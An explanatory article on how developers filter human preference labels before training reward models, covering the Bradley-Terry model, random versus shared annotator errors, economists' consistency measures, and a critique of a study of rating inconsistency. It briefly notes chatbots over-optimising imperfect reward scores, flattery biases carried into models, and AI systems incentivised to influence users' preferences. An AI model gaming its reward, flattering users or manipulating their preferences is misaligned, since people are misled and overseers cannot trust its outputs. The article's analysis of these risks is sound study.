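# Filtering human preference labels for reward models: consistency and understanding of consequences

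## How human comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores possible answers to a prompt. Chatbot developers train reward models on human judgments, then use the scores to train the chatbot. The judgments are usually comparisons. An annotator, in most cases a paid worker, looks at two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

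Some preference labels are less reliable than others because annotators get tired, contradict themselves, and sometimes choose between answers whose consequences they have not understood. Developers can respond with a filter, a rule that decides which labels enter training and in what form. Whether a filter helps depends on the kind of mistake it removes, because of how training converts labels into scores.

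### Collecting preference labels

Comparisons are useful when people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equally good or say they could not compare them. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train behaviours such as a backflip by a simulated robot.

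*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) later applied the same idea to text. The team hired about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, to judge answers from versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model's training set had far more labels than its 33,000 prompts. Labels from one ranking are closely related. When the team shuffled all the labels into one pool, the reward model overfitted, meaning it matched the training labels too closely and predicted new ones badly. The team solved this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt together during training.

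Many interfaces have annotators rate how strongly they prefer one answer to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes scales of five or eight steps that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training, which discards the strength of the preference. The preferred answer may also be incorrect, since a label only records that the annotator preferred it to the alternative shown.

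Customers wrote most of the prompts for which OpenAI's contractors labelled data, so the contractors had to infer what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could misread a customer's intention.

Annotators often disagree. In the OpenAI project, training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% for people comparing summaries. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that its authors agreed with hired labelers on only 38% of sentiment judgments and 46% of summaries. Those two rates are better than they look because the labelers picked from four answers, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), so guessing would have given 25%.

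### From comparisons to scores

To get from such labels to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns every item a hidden strength, a positive number, and sets the probability that item A beats item B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. With d for A's score minus B's score:

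P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring option's chance rises to 73% when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

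The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a next word. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood: they adjust its parameters until the labels that people actually gave become as probable as possible. In practice they minimise a loss, which for a single label is

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))) ]

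Suppose the model currently scores A two points above B. A label for A then has a loss of 0.13, and a label for B has a loss of 2.13. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore change the parameters much more than labels that confirm them. With many labels on the same pair, these effects balance when the predicted share of votes for A equals the observed share, q. The fitted difference in scores is then log(q / (1 − q)).

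Real data sets rarely contain many labels for the same pair. The reward model pools information across similar pairs, so "many labels" in this calculation means labels on many similar comparisons.

Bradley and Terry's formula has no separate term for mistakes, so any split vote counts as a sign that the two answers are close in quality, whatever caused the split. If every pair in the OpenAI project had the same true difference in quality and annotators judged independently, 72.6% agreement would correspond to a difference of about 1.6.

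### How the scores shape another model

Once developers have fitted the reward model, they usually freeze it and use it in place of the annotators. The chatbot produces answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The effect can be large. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

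A chatbot trained hard to maximize an imperfect score can end up producing text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the ideal result in closed form: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(score / λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. A large λ keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, while a small λ makes it almost certain to choose the higher-scoring answer even when the scores differ only modestly.

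Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula for the probability of a preference as reward model training does, so mistaken labels affect both in much the same way.

### Random mistakes and shared misreadings

Suppose a prompt asks how to leave a phone contract early. Answer A explains the cancellation fee and how to negotiate it. Answer B recommends stopping the payments, which sounds easier but would damage the customer's credit record. Assume A's true score is 2 higher than B's, so 88% of annotators who understand both answers prefer A.

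Suppose first that slips of attention flip 20% of the labels at random. A now receives 0.8 × 88% plus 0.2 × 12% of the votes, or about 73%. The fitted difference shrinks from 2 to about 0.99, but A still scores higher.

Now suppose that there are no slips, but 60% of annotators overlook the credit record and judge as if B were two points better. A's share of the votes falls to 42% and the fitted difference to about −0.31, so the reward model ranks B above A.

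The table also shows what happens to a chatbot trained on each set of scores, assuming that λ is 0.1 and that the chatbot can give only these two answers, which were equally likely before training.

| Labels | Votes for A | Fitted difference | Chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 88% | 2.00 | over 99.9% |
| 20% flipped at random | 73% | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 60% of annotators misread | 42% | −0.31 | 4% |

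With a penalty this light, the random slips barely harm the finished chatbot, even though they halved the fitted difference. With the misreading, a slim majority of bad votes is enough to make the chatbot give bad advice nearly every time.

The calculation is the same in both rows, but the error rates differ, at 20% and 60%, because carelessness alone can't make most votes wrong. An annotator who clicks at random still votes for A half the time, which can blur the ranking but not reverse it. A misreading that many people share pushes their votes in one direction, so more than half of the votes can be wrong. Christiano and colleagues corrected for carelessness in their model by assuming a 10% chance that the person responds at random, however obvious the right choice is. That correction doesn't help against a misreading, because it assumes that errors fall evenly on both sides.

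More labels do not correct the misreading either. If three annotators judge the phone-contract pair and the majority decides, A's chance of winning rises from 73% to 82% under random slips but falls from 42% to 39% under the misreading. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the most common label among three people matched the researchers' own judgments 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single labels, as one would expect if much of the error was random.

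A misreading can also distort the ranking when only a minority of annotators make it. Suppose a third answer, C, is 1.5 points worse than A and half a point better than B, and annotators have compared B and C only with A. If 20% of annotators misread B but everyone understands C, the fitted scores put B 0.99 below A and C 1.5 below A, so B wrongly ranks above C. Random slips at the same rate on both comparisons would put B 0.99 below A and C 0.80 below, which keeps the correct order. Whether wrong labels are concentrated on one kind of answer matters more than how many there are. Lambert lists several biases that are concentrated in this way, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, and flattery, and warns that they pass easily from the labels into the finished model.

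### Dropping, flipping and reweighting labels

A filter can drop, flip or reweight a label it finds suspect. Dropping removes the label from training. Flipping swaps the chosen and rejected answers. Reweighting multiplies the label's loss by a factor, usually between 0 and 1, so that the label affects the scores less. Christiano and colleagues used simple forms of two of these methods. They left out pairs that the person could not compare, and they counted a tie as half a vote for each clip.

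Suppose the phone-contract pair has 1,000 labels, 600 of them from annotators who misread answer B, and a filter identifies those 600 perfectly. Dropping them leaves 400 labels, 88% of them for A, and returns the fitted difference to 2. Flipping them also restores the difference to 2 and keeps all 1,000 labels. Giving them half weight raises the difference to only 0.22, so A again scores slightly higher than B.

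Flipping looks best here only because the example assumes that people who misread an answer always choose the opposite of what they would have chosen had they understood it. In practice, someone who misunderstood an answer might have made the same choice after a proper explanation. Flipping a label assumes we know what the person would have chosen, while dropping it assumes only that the label is poor evidence. Flipping also does more harm when the filter is wrong. If the filter flags a sound vote for A, dropping loses that vote, while flipping turns it into a vote for B.

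Dropping noisy labels can hurt a reward model, because they still carry some information. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the reward model predicted preferences better when its training data included labels that annotators had given with low confidence. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not help either. This makes sense if the errors are random, since labels that are right 60% of the time still favor the correct choice on average. Dropping labels is an improvement when they are wrong more often than right.

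### Choices as evidence of what people want

Reward modelling infers what people prefer from what they click, just as economists infer it from what people buy. Economists call this revealed preference. If a shopper could have had either of two baskets of goods and took the first, the economist concludes that she preferred it. Rawat traces the formal version to Samuelson, who in 1938 stated a condition that a buyer's choices over different budgets must meet. The formula for P above is also used in economics, where it is called a binary logit model of choice.

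People's choices may not reflect their preferences. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry that records a user taking Doritos whenever they are there and infers that the user prefers them. The user may want to eat better but be giving in to habit. The chapter also lists fatigue, limited attention and the setting of the choice as reasons why behaviour can differ from preference, and applies them to annotators. Rawat similarly cautions that a reward model may produce a useful chatbot, but its scores do not measure anyone's welfare without further assumptions.

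A filter is meant to identify the labels for which the inference is safe. It can check whether a label agrees with the same person's other labels, and whether the person understood the options. An annotator who always overlooks the credit record will keep choosing B from one week to the next, even when the two answers swap places on the screen, so a check for agreement with her own other labels would pass every one of them. Another annotator may know exactly what two answers would lead to, find them almost equally good, and choose differently on different days, and the same check would flag him.

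## What it means for preference labels to be consistent

An annotator's preference labels are consistent when they agree with one another, even if they disagree with every other annotator's labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, distinguish four kinds of consistency: over time, across orders of presentation, across wordings, and across related questions. Economists and statisticians add transitivity, which requires all of a person's comparisons to fit into one ranking.

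### Repeats, swapped order and new wording

The simplest check of consistency is to show an annotator the same prompt and two answers twice, with nothing changed, and see whether she picks the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues treat frequent switching as a sign of non-attitudes, the political scientist Philip Converse's term for responses people give when they have no opinion. In 1964 Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated.

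Even annotators with real opinions sometimes change their choice when they label the same pair of answers twice. If an annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, her two labels will match 79% of the time when the answers' scores differ by 2, and only 50% of the time when the scores are equal. A filter that drops labels that don't match will therefore remove a larger share of the labels for pairs with close scores.

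The effect of a consistency filter on the scores depends on the kind of error. Suppose that every annotator judges the phone-contract pair from the previous section twice, independently, and that the filter drops both labels when they differ. If random slips have flipped 20% of the labels, filtering raises the fitted difference from 0.99 to 1.97, close to the true value of 2. This closeness is partly luck, because the same filter would raise an error-free difference from 2 to 4. If instead 60% of annotators overlook the credit record, filtering moves the difference from −0.31 to −0.39, slightly further in the wrong direction, because those annotators tend to make the same mistake twice.

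To check whether the order of the answers affects an annotator's choice, a developer shows the same two answers again with their positions swapped. A consistent annotator picks the same answer, which is now on the other side. Someone who always clicks on the left would pass every repeat that keeps the original order but fail when the answers are swapped.

A wording check changes the text but not its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the finding that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate". Order and wording are both frames, which are features of how options are presented that don't change the options.

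Sometimes only a person who understands the options can see that two wordings are equivalent. *A Method for Evaluating the Quality of Financial Decision Making* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2014) compares a promise of $24 in 15 days with a $10 investment that earns 6% a day, compounded daily, for 15 days. The two are worth the same, subject to rounding, so someone who values them very differently has probably misjudged compound interest. A check that changes the wording in this way also tests comprehension, which repeating the same question cannot do.

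### Related questions and transitivity

An annotator who marks down an answer about phone contracts for hiding a fee should also mark down an answer about gym memberships that hides one. Ghafouri and colleagues call this cross-item consistency. To check it, a developer needs several items on the same concern and a record of who gave each label. It is the least exact of the checks, because no two questions are exactly alike. An annotator may accept a blunt tone in advice about code and reject it in advice about bereavement without being inconsistent.

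Transitivity requires that an annotator who prefers answer A to B and B to C, all for the same prompt, also prefers A to C. If she picks C over A instead, her three labels form a cycle, and no set of scores can put every chosen answer above the one it was chosen over. Such scores always exist when the labels contain no cycle. A reward model trained on only these three labels would score A, B and C equally.

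Even a careful annotator can produce a cycle by comparing A and B on accuracy, B and C on length, and C and A on tone.

A labeler can also pass all of these checks for poor reasons. Someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice when a comparison is repeated or the answers swap positions, and will never produce a cycle of preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also pass, even if the developer meant something else by it.

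### Cycles in majority votes

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

Dropping a label to break this cycle would discard someone's sound judgment. When different people judge the pairs, a developer can tell whether a cycle reflects one person's confusion or several people's honest disagreement only if the data show who gave each label. Economists face the same problem with household spending. Dean (2015), in *Testing for Rationality*, mentions studies that test whether a household's contradictory purchases can be explained as different members' choices. Ranking answers despite such disagreement is a separate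 problem from detecting errors.

### When a changed label is a change of mind

Suppose an annotator compares two answers in March and picks the one that recommends stopping payments on a phone. In April she learns that missed payments damage a credit record, and in May she picks the other answer. Her labels contradict each other, but only the March label is mistaken, so a filter that drops both would also discard the better one.

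Two labels from the same person can also conflict because their tastes changed, in which case neither label is an error. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a user called Alice who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to disregard this and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier and later preferences. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, such as those the person has at the start, at the end, or at each moment. They concluded that each one either risks encouraging the AI to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be practical. Always keeping the most recent label therefore favors the person's later preferences, though whether those should take priority is unsettled.

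Preferences may also depend on circumstances that the data leave out. Dean gives the example of someone who prefers an umbrella to a bicycle only when it rains. The choices look contradictory to an observer who doesn't know the weather. An annotator might likewise prefer a short answer when she imagines a user on a phone and a detailed one when she imagines a user at a desk.

More repeats can help distinguish a lasting change from guessing, because someone who has changed her mind should switch once and stay there. But four repeats aren't enough, because an annotator clicking at random would switch exactly once 38% of the time (in 6 of the 16 possible sequences of four labels). With eight repeats, the chance falls to about 5%. Asking the annotator why she changed her label would usually be cheaper than collecting more repeats.

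### How economists measure inconsistency

Economists use two rules to test whether choices are consistent. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), a person who chooses x when she could have had y must never choose y when she could have had x. The generalized axiom (GARP) extends this to chains of choices. If a series of choices ranks x above y, perhaps through other options in between, she must not choose y at prices where x would have cost less.

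For preference labels, WARP corresponds to the check on repeats and GARP to the check for cycles. An annotator who judges three pairs once each and produces a cycle satisfies WARP, because she never judged the same pair twice, but violates GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function explains them, meaning that the options can be scored so that every choice is the best one the person could afford.

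One inconsistent choice is enough to violate either rule, and Dean notes that real data almost always do. Economists therefore measure how inconsistent a person's choices are. An example adapted from Dean shows how the measures differ. A shopper has $10 to spend each week. In the first week, apples and pears cost $2 each, and she buys one apple and four pears. In the second week, apples cost $3 and pears $1, and she buys three apples and one pear. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket and had money left over, so her choices violate WARP.

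Afriat's efficiency index is the largest share of every budget that can be kept before the contradiction returns. In the first week the other basket cost $8. If her budget had been just under $8, she could not have afforded that basket, so her choice would not have shown that she preferred the one she bought. Her index is therefore 0.8. Another shopper who bought two apples and three pears in the first week, and the same basket as her in the second, would score 0.9, because his contradiction wastes less money. Preference labels have no prices, so this index cannot be applied to them directly.

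The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest subset of choices that contains no contradiction. It is 1 out of 2 for both shoppers, because dropping either week's purchase removes the contradiction and the index doesn't depend on how much money is at stake. Unlike Afriat's index, it applies to preference labels unchanged, and it describes a filter that drops as few labels as possible to make the rest consistent.

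Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) proposed the swaps index in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*. For any possible ranking of the options, it adds up how many better options the person passed over in each choice, and it then takes the ranking with the lowest total:

swaps index = minimum over rankings of Σ (share of choices in which the person picks a from menu M) × (number of options in M ranked above a)

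Picking the worst of four answers adds three swaps, because three answers rank above it, while picking the second best adds one. Under Houtman-Maks, either mistake counts as one removal. The difference matters when annotators pick from several answers, as the labelers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did. With only two answers, at most one can rank above the chosen one, so the swaps index equals the share of labels that a Houtman-Maks filter would drop.

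Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that the ranking with the fewest swaps is the person's true ranking if, for any two options, she picks the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. Choices that follow Bradley and Terry's formula meet this condition, but the choices of someone who keeps misreading an answer do not.

### Consistency and household wealth

Filtering labels by consistency rests on the assumption that consistent people choose better. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested whether people who chose more consistently in an experiment were also more successful outside it. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red account by choosing a spot on a line. The line determined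 how many points they had to give up in one account to gain a point in the other, and it changed from round to round. A computer picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. Participants received their earnings from one randomly chosen round, at four points to the euro.

Afriat's index averaged 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated participants who chose at random. About 23% of the participants had no violations. According to the study's online appendix, the largest contradiction-free subset averaged 22.4 of the 25 choices, so a Houtman-Maks filter would drop an average of 2.6 choices per person.

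Choi and colleagues studied wealth in 517 households in which the person mainly responsible for the finances had taken part. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, a rise of one standard deviation in that person's Afriat index was associated with 18% more wealth (15% to 19% in other versions of the analysis). With the Houtman-Maks index, each additional contradiction-free choice was associated with about 7% more wealth. Adding measures of risk tolerance, conscientiousness and expected lifespan barely changed the result.

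These are correlations across people, so they give a developer some reason to trust a consistent annotator more, but they don't show that any particular contradictory label is wrong. Consistency may not carry over well between tasks either. Researchers had estimated how often each of 624 participants chose at random in another experiment on risk, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.18.

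The experiment also shows that someone can choose consistently but badly. A participant who put every point in the blue account would get a perfect consistency score, even though blue was often more expensive and no more likely to pay out. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice with the accounts reversed, much as a developer might swap the order of two answers on the screen. With these included, the average score fell to 0.733. The stricter score did not help explain wealth after they accounted for the ordinary score, perhaps because it was a noisier measure of the same ability.

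### One cycle among four answers

Suppose an annotator compares four answers to one prompt in pairs and gives six labels. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she prefers all three to D. The labels contain one cycle, among A, B and C.

Kendall and Babington Smith devised what Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method*, calls one of the earliest and most widespread measures of inconsistency for such data. It depends on d, the number of three-answer cycles, and n, the number of answers. When n is even, the formula is

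coefficient = 1 − 24d / (n³ − 4n)

For an odd number of answers, the denominator is n³ − n. The coefficient is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. Here d is 1 and n is 4, so the coefficient is 1 − 24/48 = 0.5. That is a poor score, since random clicks on the six pairs would also produce one cycle on average. But it is weak evidence of guessing, because a quarter of the possible label patterns contain exactly one cycle and 38% contain none.

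The Houtman-Maks index is 5 out of 6 because removing one label is enough to make the rest consistent. Removing any one of three labels breaks the cycle, and each choice leaves a different answer ranked first.

| Label dropped | Ranking that remains |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A, D |
| B over C | C, A, B, D |
| C over A | A, B, C, D |

The test shows that a label must be removed to make the set consistent, but it doesn't identify which one. A filter that arbitrarily removes one of the three labels comparing A, B and C creates a winner that the annotator's labels do not support. If the developer keeps all six labels, a reward model trained on them will score A, B and C equally and D below them, which may be closer to what she thinks.

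Other information can help settle which comparisons to remove. Dean describes a version of the Houtman-Maks index that gives each comparison a weight and finds the set with the lowest total weight whose removal makes the rest consistent. Suppose the weights reflect how strong each preference is, and an annotator marked A as much better than B, B as much better than C, and C as only slightly better than A. This method would drop her preference for C over A. Weighting by strength relies on stronger preferences being more trustworthy, which will not hold if she has confidently misread an answer.

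A second cycle can make the problem easier to locate. Suppose the annotator had picked D over A and left her other labels unchanged. Her labels would then contain two three-answer cycles, the most that four answers allow, and the coefficient would fall to 0. The Houtman-Maks index would still be 5 out of 6, but the only single label she could drop to make the rest consistent would be her preference for A over B, which is part of both cycles. Dropping it leaves the ranking B, C, D, A. The two measures disagree because one label can create several cycles. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, noted that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting three-answer cycles only by the method's simplicity and convenience.

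Even here, the label that the filter drops may be correct. A could be the best answer, and the annotator could have mistakenly ranked it below both C and D. If slips are independent and affect 20% of labels, one slip is four times as likely as two. But if she misunderstood A, that could explain both mistakes, and the filter would remove the only comparison in which she judged A correctly.

### Why the smallest removal is hard to find

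A computer can easily check whether a large set of labels contains a cycle, but finding the fewest labels to drop so that no cycles remain is much harder. Each cycle must lose at least one label, and a label can belong to many cycles, so the best label to remove from one cycle depends on which labels are removed from the others. Dean notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the data grow.

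The most direct method is to go through every possible ranking and count the labels that contradict it. This is manageable for four answers, which have 24 possible rankings, and for nine, which have 362,880, but twenty answers have more than two billion billion. Better methods avoid most of this work in practical cases. Dean describes an algorithm that handles data sets about ten times larger than earlier methods in economics could. Even so, Choi and colleagues had 25 choices per person and, for a few participants, could calculate only an upper limit on the index.

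This is a smaller problem for preference labels because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. No cycle can run from one prompt to another, so a filter can handle each prompt separately. The problem becomes serious only when a single prompt has many answers whose comparisons contain many overlapping cycles.

### Labels that cannot be tested

A more common obstacle is that no two labels share an answer. Dean points out that two choices from sets with no options in common will look perfectly rational whatever the person picks. The same is true when each prompt has one pair of answers and one annotator judges each pair once. With 10,000 such labels, the Houtman-Maks index is 10,000 out of 10,000 even if everyone clicked at random. A developer could still check for consistency across prompts, but would first have to decide which prompts raise the same concern.

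Labels that come from rankings have a similar weakness. The 36 labels that Ouyang and colleagues drew from a ranking of nine answers cannot contain a cycle, because a ranking puts the answers in order. If a contractor had judged the 36 pairs separately by clicking at random, the labels would have been free of cycles only about once in 190,000 attempts.

A developer can test the consistency of single-pair labels by repeating some pairs, or by adding a third answer to some prompts and collecting all three comparisons. One set of three comparisons is weak evidence, because someone clicking at random avoids a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) 75% of the time. Over 20 sets, a random clicker has only about a 0.3% chance of producing no cycles.

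## How consistent annotators are in practice

Because few preference data sets contain repeated judgments, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing collections of ratings for repeats and near-repeats. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a machine-learning conference paper, they argue that many of the responses developers train on are not preferences. One annotator, for example, gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They show convincingly that some people's ratings vary a lot, but their figures for how common this is, and for what would happen if developers filtered out inconsistent annotators, are much less reliable.

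### Four classes of response

The paper sorts responses into four classes according to how much they reveal about what the annotator values.

Non-attitudes are answers people give without having an opinion. They show up as large swings in scores on content that gives no reason for scores to vary, such as a greeting. Annotators form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. These show up as different scores for content that people could reasonably judge in more than one way, or for two wordings of the same request. Measurement artifacts come from failures of the task, such as an annotator misreading the scale, and produce scores that make no sense for the content. A genuine preference is stable over time and across wordings, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts their behavior. It can still be unsettled, in which case scores move moderately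 on a question the person plausibly cares about.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers drop or downweight non-attitudes, redesign the question when preferences are constructed, and repair the task or screen annotators when there are artifacts. Only genuine preferences should go into training as they are.

The paper argues that a statistical model with a separate error rate for each annotator can't replace sorting these problems, because it doesn't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which is worth learning, but there is nothing to learn from someone with no preference. Scores alone don't distinguish the two either. The paper acknowledges that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores, so someone has to read the content and decide whether a preference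 about it is plausible.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

For the first collection, PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants rated answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs of near-identical items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart. In 65 of these pairs, both the prompt and the answer were identical, and in 44 of those the answers also came from the same model. The scores in these 44 cases differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The team classified each case based on content type, answer quality, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

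| Class | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that repeated the prompt word for word: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

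The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the team selected because the scores disagreed, so it is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among PRISM ratings or ratings in general.

The classes also depend heavily on the coding rules. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight factual questions, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or writing tasks were. The paper treats this pattern as evidence that the classes are meaningful, but the coders used the type of content to assign the classes, so the rules produce much of the pattern. An annotator might also give a greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it and 50 because it is unremarkable, which would be confusion about the scale and belong under measurement artifacts.

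Some of the 44 repeats may come from a single turn, although Ghafouri and colleagues treat them all as ratings from different occasions. From the second turn of a PRISM conversation onwards, participants rated two answers from the same model together, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. One repeat is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which a person would write only after receiving advice, so its two scores, 100 and 50, could come from the same turn. Any repeats from a single turn are still poor data, but they are weak evidence of whether an opinion lasts.

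A rating can also change without changing the preference label. Suppose an annotator scores one answer 87 in March and 54 in May, and scores another answer 40 both times. Her rating of the first answer has dropped by 33 points, but she still prefers it to the second. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider because it records how strongly people like an answer, though they acknowledge that it is more demanding than a simple comparison and adds noise to each person's ratings.

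### How common the gaps are in PRISM

The paper's figures for PRISM as a whole do not agree with each other. Its main results give 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%, and an average gap of 23.7 points across all the pairs. The other 547 pairs differ by less than 15 points, so the 136 would have to differ by almost 59 points on average to produce that overall average, but the 44 that the team examined closely differ by an average of 35.

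An appendix reports that 55% of a much larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent. The average gap and the claim that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs probably both come from this pool. But participants wrote fewer than 20 prompts each on average, which seems too few to yield about 30 near-identical pairs per person unless the pool includes different answers to the same prompt. A 15-point gap between two different answers would be ordinary, since one may be better. The 20% figure is the safer of the two, and it implies that four in five near-identical pairs received scores within 15 points of each other.

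### Similar requests in PluriHarms

The second collection comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harm of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of requests with similar meanings. They used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how close two texts are. They found seven pairs, each rated by up to 100 annotators, which gave 673 observations.

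The team judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of the observations on these pairs (47 of 281), an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Equivalent pair | Average scores | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Bypassing safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

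The three pairs are probably not all equivalent. One reactor request asks how to override controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximize power output while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The first scored 15 points higher on average, a large enough difference to suggest that many annotators saw a difference in meaning, perhaps because more power sounds like something an operator might legitimately want. One annotator gave the two requests 100 and 0, which is harder to explain this way.

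In the app pair the averages are almost equal, so the individual gaps must have gone in both directions, which looks more like instability. The two requests still differ, though, since one specifies that the weaknesses will not be exploited and the other asks for detailed steps. In comparing other pairs, the team counted a stated safe purpose as a reason for a lower harm score.

Embeddings can't establish whether two requests ask for the same thing. Li and colleagues accepted a similarity of 0.7, on a scale where identical texts score 1, and one researcher then decided which pairs were equivalent. They had used a language model to write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. If the matched requests are versions of the same original, the model wrote them to differ in harm, which is another reason to be cautious about treating them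 as equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues expected one request in each of the other four pairs to score higher, for example because it was more graphic or concerned younger children. In 31 of 392 observations, an annotator scored the milder request more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The team classifies this as a non-attitude but admits that the person may have misunderstood the scale.

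These results explain why the paper gives two very different rates for PluriHarms. The higher rate, 35.7%, counts all 240 observations in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, whichever pair they came from. In about 106 of those, the annotator correctly gave the more harmful request the higher score. The lower rate, 11.6%, counts only the 47 large gaps on equivalent pairs and the 31 reversals. It is the better estimate of inconsistency, although it still depends on the researcher's view of what each request means.

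A small follow-up survey does little to resolve the matter. Fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded requests, and the average scores moved by 17.7 points. Yet only two of them (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more on rewordings. It is hard to see how the averages could move so far if so few people changed their scores that much.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain these gaps. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the variation between annotators, so a developer could not use these traits to screen out inconsistent people in advance.

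### Whether consistent annotators judge more harshly

A consistency filter might change the overall verdicts as well as reduce noise. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each annotator. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the team kept the assignments on which all three agreed. For every theme in which an annotator had rated at least five requests, the team calculated

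inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many of her scores picked at random

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as they do in general. A lower ratio means that she gives similar scores to requests on that theme. Most annotators had average ratios below 1.

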